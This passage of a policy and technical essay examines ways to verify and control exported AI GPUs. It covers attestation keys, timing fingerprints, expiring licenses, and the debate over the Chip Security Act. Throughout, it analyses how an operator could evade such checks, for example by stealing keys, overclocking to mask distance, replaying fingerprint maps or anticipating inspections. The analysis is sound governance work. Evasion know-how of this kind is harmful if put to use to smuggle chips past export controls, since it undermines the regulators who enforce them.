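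A stolen attestation key should stop working once the verifier requires a new firmware release, because the key changes whenever the measured firmware changes. But an operator who has the secret in the fuses, which never changes, could derive each new attestation key.

The damage from a stolen key also depends on how the verifier identifies chips. If it accepts a report from any genuine GPU, the operator could use one stolen key to sign reports for thousands of GPUs. If it requests a report from each specific chip, the operator has to extract the key from every GPU it wants to hide.

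### Identifying a GPU without a key

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, May 2026) proposes recognizing GPUs by their physical irregularities, so that there would be no key to steal. Manufacturing imperfections make two GPUs of the same model slightly different, and some of these differences affect timing.

The program makes the GPU's processing units race each other. On each unit, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) waits for a short delay and then adds one to a shared counter. The number it reads from the counter gives its place in the race. The results of many races form the fingerprint.

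A single fingerprint would be easy to record and replay, so the program takes a number, called a seed, that determines the threads and the delays. Each seed produces a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many secret seeds before selling it. Later, a server would send the chip one of those seeds, time the reply and compare it with the recorded fingerprint.

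Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s with two seeds and ten runs per seed, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two by finding the closest match.

| Method | GPUs identified correctly | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One test run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| The better match from two test runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

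These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 GPUs is a small sample. At an error rate of 1.2%, a single round of checks on 10,000 GPUs would misidentify about 120, and the rate could be higher because each GPU would have many more possible matches. Every fingerprint in the experiment also came from one of 24 known GPUs. A regulator would need to reject unknown GPUs too, which requires a limit on how different two fingerprints from the same chip can be. Most fingerprints from the same GPU were similar, but Tee and Happel found that a GPU occasionally produced one that was very different from its others.

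Small changes in the program's running time are a problem for location checks. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% change is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal in glass fiber to travel 2,900 kilometers and back. An operator who made the program run 1% faster, perhaps by overclocking the GPU, could therefore move the GPU 2,900 kilometers farther from the server without changing the total response time.

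Registration would also take almost 12 hours per GPU. Using a fresh seed every day for five years requires 1,825 seeds, and the manufacturer would have to run the program eight times for each seed before selling the GPU.

Tee and Happel haven't yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same through shipping, restarts and changes in temperature, or that nobody can simulate a GPU well enough to predict its output. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an operator who defeats the known ones may still face a new one.

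*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* provides some evidence that another kind of fingerprint, a map of the delays between a GPU's processing units and its memory, is stable. An RTX 5090's map hardly changed over six hours at full load. The method also distinguished this GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but those are different products. Telling apart two GPUs of the same model is much harder, and the paper relies on earlier research for that.

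The paper combines its fingerprint with network timing. After the researchers discarded one faulty measurement, 168 probes placed a B200 within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. The probes timed replies from the server's network port, so they located the host, and the fingerprint has to establish that the GPU is attached to it. That may work for a cloud customer who runs the test themselves. Under an export rule, the operator would run the test and could save the fingerprint map, which barely changes, then resubmit it after moving the GPU.

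Neither fingerprint reveals what firmware a GPU is running, so a regulator who needs to know that would still need attestation. The regulator could also use the fingerprint as a second check of the GPU's identity, in case someone had stolen the GPU's signing key.

### Approval that has to be renewed

So far, an operator who stops answering requests for signed evidence still has working GPUs. IAPS suggests that regulators might eventually lock down chips remotely if the chips are misused or found in restricted places. The operator could block the lockdown command, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that only an expiring license, like Petrie's dead man's switch, would work reliably.

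Attestation can supply the evidence for each renewal. In a design that combines it with Petrie's random-number licenses, one round would work like this:

1. Before its current approval runs out, the GPU's firmware generates a random number. The GPU signs this number together with its attestation report and the server's challenge.
2. The host carries the signed message to the regulator's server.
3. The server verifies the report and applies any other tests, such as a timed reply or a comparison with the sales record.
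4. If the GPU passes, the server signs an approval that contains the chip's ID, the chip's random number and a new allowance of use.
5. The host carries the approval back.
6. The firmware verifies the approval and increases the allowance. If the allowance reaches zero first, the firmware halts the compute cores.

The server's random challenge prevents the operator from submitting an old report, and the chip's random number prevents the operator from reusing or stockpiling approvals.

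Fleet Intelligence already has host software that carries the evidence, a remote service that checks it and a signed result, but the GPU doesn't wait for that result before it computes. The last step, making the check binding, would require firmware that makes the GPU wait. The operator would also have to be unable to bypass that firmware by any of the methods that defeat firmware checks in general.

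The server can also use facts that no chip could observe. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of requiring a license for very large training runs and granting it only to developers who have passed an audit. If a developer later broke a rule, the regulator could refuse to renew its license.

Under this design, if an operator answers only for its compliant chips, only those chips keep running. An operator with a stolen attestation key could still obtain approvals for a GPU in a forbidden place. But each approval works on only one chip, and the attestation key can't sign approvals. Once the regulator discovered the theft, it could refuse to renew the GPU's approval, and the GPU would stop when its allowance ran out.

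Renewals also have to be practical for the regulator. Petrie's calculation for the 2025 off-switch design assumes a million chips, each with a thousand security blocks that each need two licenses a day. That requires two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. If the firmware instead handled one approval for the whole chip, the same schedule would require only about 23 a second, but an attacker would have only one check to defeat.

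### What silence and network failures cost

Suppose an operator has 1,024 GPUs that each earn $2 an hour, or about $49,000 a day in total.

| Event | The server only collects evidence | The GPU needs a renewed approval |
|---|---|---|
| The operator stops answering | The GPUs keep earning; any penalty depends on someone noticing and acting | The GPUs stop when their allowances run out, at a cost of $49,000 a day |
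| An honest operator loses its connection | The GPUs keep earning; the operator has to explain a gap in the reports | A short outage has no effect, but a long one stops the GPUs |
| The verification server fails | Every customer has a gap in its reports | If the failure lasts long enough, every customer's GPUs stop |

If the system relies only on evidence, a cloud company that fails to send it could lose its official partner status with NVIDIA, but an owner of smuggled chips may lose nothing. If a chip also needs its approval renewed to keep running, it stops working for either owner when the approval lapses, whether or not anyone is investigating.

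The length of each approval determines how much an honest operator risks. If an approval lasts for a time A and the GPU renews it at intervals of R, the GPU can always survive an outage of

A − R

However, an operator whom the regulator has cut off can keep computing for up to A. If approvals last seven days and renew daily, an honest operator can lose its connection for six days without harm, and a smuggled GPU can run for up to seven days. An eight-day outage could stop the honest operator's GPUs for two days, at a cost of about $98,000 in this example. Thirty-day approvals would prevent that loss but let a smuggled GPU run for up to 30 days.

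Wrong refusals can stall training even when the network works. GPUs that train a model together have to exchange results, so one halted GPU can hold up all the others. If one GPU in 10,000 wrongly failed to renew, a job on 1,024 GPUs would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such GPU. At the 1.2% error rate of a single fingerprint test, the job would almost certainly include one. An error rate that would cause only a few unnecessary inspections could therefore make a binding check unusable, unless the regulator allowed several attempts before the old approval expired.

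Relying on one verification server is already a nuisance for users of attestation. Intel's attestation service forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's. According to Intel's documentation, the customer gets an error instead of a token if NVIDIA's service is unavailable, and a long delay may cause the challenge to expire. A customer waiting to start a confidential job can try again later. If GPUs had to keep renewing their approvals, the same failure would use up the safety margin of every GPU that depended on the server.

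O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could also slow down instead of stopping when its approval expires. An honest operator could then keep some essential services running during a long outage, but an operator who deliberately stopped answering would get the same reduced capacity.

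## The dispute over mandatory checks in firmware

A GPU that needs renewed approval to keep running must have firmware that can halt it. Operators have little reason to accept such firmware voluntarily, but a law could require it. Since 2025, American legislators have proposed making it possible to verify where exported chips are and preventing unlicensed chips from starting. Verifying location requires only evidence, which a regulator could get from inspectors or from software at any level. Preventing a chip from starting requires a binding check, which on existing GPUs would have to run in signed firmware. Much of the public argument doesn't distinguish between the two proposals, so an objection to one is often presented as an objection to both.

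### Foster's two aims

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) describes a plan by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who designed computer chips during his earlier career as a particle physicist. The plan would give the Commerce Department six months to write two rules. One would have regulators track chips to make sure they stayed where their export licenses allowed, and the other would prevent chips without a proper license from booting. Foster said much of the tracking technology was already in NVIDIA's chips. The boot rule would be technically harder, but he wanted discussions with chipmakers to begin on both.

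Since an operator could edit a boot rule out of the kernel driver, it belongs in the GPU's start-up firmware.

According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that a stricter bill would follow in the new year. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and the license would have to be verified before the chip could connect. If "connect" means joining a network, an operator could still train a model on unlicensed GPUs in an isolated data center.

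### What the Chip Security Act would require

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. That version would have required companies to include location-verification technology in their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Later versions give the Commerce Department more choice.

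The bill's House sponsor, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defense bill in June 2026. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". The definition lists four kinds:

| Mechanism in the bill | Where its code would run |
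|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | Nowhere; people count the chips |
| Periodic attestations by a US company or another entity that Commerce considers reliable | Nowhere; the company confirms that it can account for its chips |
| Timed replies to a trusted landmark server | Secure software or firmware |
| Any other method that Commerce finds convincing | Any placement |

In the second row, "attestation" means a company's own statement, not a report that a chip signs.

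Software alone could therefore satisfy the definition, and so could inspections without software. The mechanism must also allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, and Commerce would decide what counts as reliable. A user-space agent that reports whatever location the operator types in would be hard to defend as reliable, but one that relays timed replies signed by the GPU would be much easier to defend.

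The inspection option also has a weakness. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" doesn't mean random. An operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can remove the evidence beforehand.

The bill doesn't require a halt. It states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in certain places.) It also doesn't direct Commerce to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. Foster's boot rule and Petrie's security blocks are well outside what the bill requires.

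*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. Huizenga's wording only avoids telling Commerce to require such features, without banning them, and another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. Lawyers could argue about how much room this leaves Commerce.

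Commerce would have to study possible improvements to the checks within two years, including what it would cost to defeat each method at scale. It could then require enhanced mechanisms up to two years after finishing the study. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic rule would be due by December 2027, but the first enhanced requirement could come as late as December 2030.

The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An H100 that stays with its current owner in Malaysia would not trigger it. This timing suits firmware checks, because manufacturers can add them most easily before shipping, but it leaves GPUs already abroad with only voluntary or contractual checks.

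### Progress through Congress

After the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, its supporters tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the bill would go into a package of amendments to the Senate's version of the Act, along with two other bills on chip exports. The House passed its version on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

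Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for the chip bills on December 3, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so Scott's was the last approval the bills needed to join the defense package. Bloomberg expected the text within days.

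As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act is close to passage but isn't law, and its final wording may differ from Huizenga's. Faisal describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests negotiators kept the options that need no code on the chip.

### The case for a legal requirement

Supporters of mandatory checks argue first that the government knows too little about chip diversion. In 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* disputed this, pointing to vendors who openly sold H100s in Shenzhen. By December 2026, Huang had told senators that smuggling did happen.

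Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the Bureau of Industry and Security had no idea which exported chips to investigate first. Even a country-level location would separate chips that were very likely still in place from those that deserved a closer look. A GPU that signs replies would be enough. It wouldn't need to stop working, because the government would use the information to direct its investigators.

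The other main argument is that the technology is ready. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that prototypes of location verification already work on H100s and that adding location to the temperature and power data chips already transmit would require little technical change. This is a fair argument about host software but not about firmware, because the temperature and power readings reach the outside world through programs that the operator controls.

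NVIDIA seems to agree, at least in private, that technical safeguards are feasible. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarizes the interview with Foster that MIT Technology Review published on November 12. Foster recalled that when such safeguards came up, NVIDIA's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

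Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so his account is one interested party's memory of a private conversation. It is still believable, because NVIDIA has since told neoclouds outside the United States to use software that it says can verify location. But the conversation was about the Chip Security Act, which an operator could satisfy with site visits, so it isn't evidence that NVIDIA could build a boot check that resists an operator with full control of the host.

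The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chip companies, opposed the tracking mandates in March 2026, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that trade associations have set an impossible condition by wanting proof that the technology works at global scale before anyone may deploy it. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce could avoid this problem by starting with a few high-risk destinations, since it could vary the requirements by region and company.

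It is fair to call a license check in GPU firmware "untested", because nobody has tried one against a serious attacker. But the word hardly describes host software, since NVIDIA's agent reports on more than 100,000 GPUs.

### The objections of NVIDIA and China

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker GPU designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. It published no evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor.

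NVIDIA denied the allegation. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a public statement that NVIDIA's GPUs have no backdoors or kill switches and shouldn't have any, because a control built into the hardware gives attackers a single point of failure. He compared such controls to the Clipper chip, a US government design from the 1990s that encrypted phone calls but let officials obtain the keys. He accepted features such as locating or wiping a lost phone because, he argued, they are optional software under the user's control.

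A user-space agent passes Reber's test because the customer decides whether to run it. Firmware that halts an unlicensed GPU fails, however well designed, because it is meant to work even when the user doesn't want it to. Anyone who accepts the test therefore has to give up on binding checks. The remaining objections are more specific, and better design can address some of them.

The Clipper comparison is weak on privacy, because Clipper's keys gave officials access to private conversations, while a key that signs licenses decrypts nothing. A thief who stole a signing key could let chips run but couldn't read a customer's model. The comparison fits better if the concern is that a government would hold power over equipment it had sold to someone else.

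### Closed firmware

NVIDIA's firmware is closed source, unlike its agent, so customers have to trust the company if it says a new release contains only a license check.

The manufacturer could publish the check's source code and make the build reproducible, which means that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. An outside auditor could then confirm what a chip runs:

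1. The auditor reads the source code and looks for functions that shouldn't be there.
2. The auditor compiles it and compares the result with the manufacturer's release, leaving out the signature.
3. If the two match, the auditor publishes the file's hash.
4. The customer requests an attestation report from the GPU and confirms that it contains that hash.

The customer could inspect the check this way but couldn't change it. That is enough for governance, which only requires that the operator not control the check.

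The large amount of other code in the GSP's firmware is the harder problem. Publishing the code for a small license check would show what the check does, but a suspicious buyer would worry about a hidden function elsewhere in the firmware. Auditors could examine the rest under a confidentiality agreement, though a Chinese company might not trust auditors chosen by NVIDIA or the US government.

Every recent NVIDIA GPU runs closed, signed firmware, so buyers can't rule out a hidden halt function even without a mandate. A mandate with a published check might leave them better informed, but the manufacturer could no longer tell them that its chips contain no halt function.

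The objection also applies to firmware that only signs reports, because its code would be just as closed. But the host carries every message, so the operator can keep copies and, if the format is public and unencrypted, read what the chip has disclosed. A dishonest designer could still hide a few bits of information in the random-looking part of a signature.

### A target for attackers

If a regulator could send a command that stopped a chip, someone who forged the command could stop many chips at once. Hospitals, banks and militaries may depend on those chips, so a hostile state would have good reason to forge the command.

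Expiring licenses remove the need for a shutdown command. A thief with the license-signing key could keep smuggled chips running, but couldn't use the key to shorten anyone's license. To stop chips, an attacker would have to block renewals until the existing licenses ran out. If licenses last seven days and renew daily, the attacker would have to keep the issuing servers down for about six days before the first honest operator's GPU stopped working. The people running the servers would notice the outage and start repairs before then.

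An intruder on an honest operator's server might also delete stored licenses or find a flaw that drains the meter. Someone with that much access can already stop the GPUs by deleting the driver, but the operator can reinstall a driver in minutes. Replacing a license requires the regulator's help, so the regulator would need a fast way to issue replacements.

Sharing the signing power among several parties reduces the danger from any one of them. If there are n key holders and a license needs m signatures, a thief has to steal m keys to forge a license. Somebody who wants to block all licenses has to disable

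n − m + 1

of the key holders, or persuade that many to refuse. The two kinds of protection pull against each other. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of theft and each holder has a 5% chance of being unavailable, all independently:

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can forge a license | Chance that nobody can get a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% |

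Requiring every key holder to sign makes forgery very unlikely, but it also lets any one of them stop all the chips by refusing. If three governments each insisted on a veto, each would have a kill switch, which is presumably what they were trying to prevent.

None of this reassures a foreign buyer who mainly fears the US government. That buyer might want its own government to hold enough keys to issue licenses over Washington's objection, but Washington could not then enforce an export rule against chips that the buyer's government wanted to protect. Key sharing works for countries that agree on the rule but distrust each other to administer it. No division of the keys will satisfy countries that disagree about the rule itself, as the United States and China do.

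Firmware that only signs reports has no shutdown function for an attacker to trigger, but it may still create other risks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location verification could compromise the systems that chips power, including those of American allies. The most obvious target is the verifier's database, which would show where thousands of valuable chips are. The chip would need little new code, since NVIDIA's recent GPUs already sign a random challenge for attestation. An agent on the host adds at least as much exposure as the firmware does, because the agent has a network connection and the firmware doesn't.

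### Wrongful shutdowns

A halt can also hurt a company that has done nothing wrong, if the regulator's database contains a mistake or its server rejects a genuine report.

Expiring licenses make it more likely that chips will be shut down by mistake. Under ordinary export enforcement, nothing happens to a chip's owner until the government acts, but a chip with an expiring license stops working if the government does nothing. If the licensing agency closed for three weeks in a budget dispute, every GPU with a seven-day approval could stop working, unless the agency's servers kept renewing approvals automatically.

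A grace period gives people time to correct errors. The Chip Security Act has a similar provision, under which Commerce could require companies to report chips that fail verification but would have to take into account a reasonable time for them to verify or repair the mechanism. A license system could keep renewing a disputed chip's approval during a review. Smugglers would file appeals too, so the extension would need a limit. In setting it, regulators would have to weigh a few weeks of extra computing for smugglers against the risk of stopping an honest company.

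O'Gara and colleagues suggest slowing the GPU down instead of halting it, which helps some customers more than others. A company that uses 1,000 GPUs to answer users' questions would lose about 0.1% of its capacity if one stopped, and slightly less if it slowed down. But if one GPU in a training job on 1,024 dropped to 10% of its normal speed, the others would have to wait for it, and the whole job could run at close to 10% of normal speed until the operator replaced that GPU. Spare GPUs and a long grace period protect training jobs better than a slowdown does.

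An error in a signed report does much less harm than an error in a mandatory check, because the company's GPUs keep working while it answers questions. This is probably the strongest practical argument for starting with reports, since a regulator could measure how often they were wrong before allowing them to stop any GPUs.

### Buyers who could go elsewhere

The Semiconductor Industry Association also warned that rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could damage trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. But the same article describes a letter from companies that back the bill, though one of them, GeoComply, is in the location-verification business and would benefit from it.

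Supporters reply that buyers have no good alternative. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites an estimate by former US official Chris McGuire that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

How far a lead like that protects sales depends on how likely buyers think a shutdown is. Suppose an American chip is worth V to a buyer and a rival chip at the same price is worth W. If the buyer expects to lose the use of the American chip with probability p, soon after purchase, the rival is the better choice when

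p > 1 − W/V

If the American chip were worth five times as much as its rival, the chance of losing it would have to exceed 80% before a buyer would do better with the rival. If it were worth only 25% more, that threshold would fall to 20%. The objection is therefore fairly weak while the gap is wide, but it would quickly become stronger if Huawei or another supplier caught up. A government that buys chips for its military may also refuse any foreign control, whatever the difference in performance.

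Huizenga's text makes some allowance for this. Commerce would assess foreign competitors every year and, subject to other conditions, could waive the requirements if complying put too great a burden on American companies. It would also recommend whether to relax export controls for countries whose chips carry security mechanisms. A buyer in Malaysia or Brazil might then prefer a chip with a check to a long wait for an export license or no chip at all.

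Firmware that only signs reports would lose fewer sales than firmware that can halt the GPU, but it would still lose some. In 2025 China asked about tracking as well as remote shutdown. The bill's rules also wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States, so foreign customers would have to accept monitoring that American customers would avoid. Site inspections would require no change to the chip, but some buyers may object to American inspectors in their data centers even more than to American firmware.
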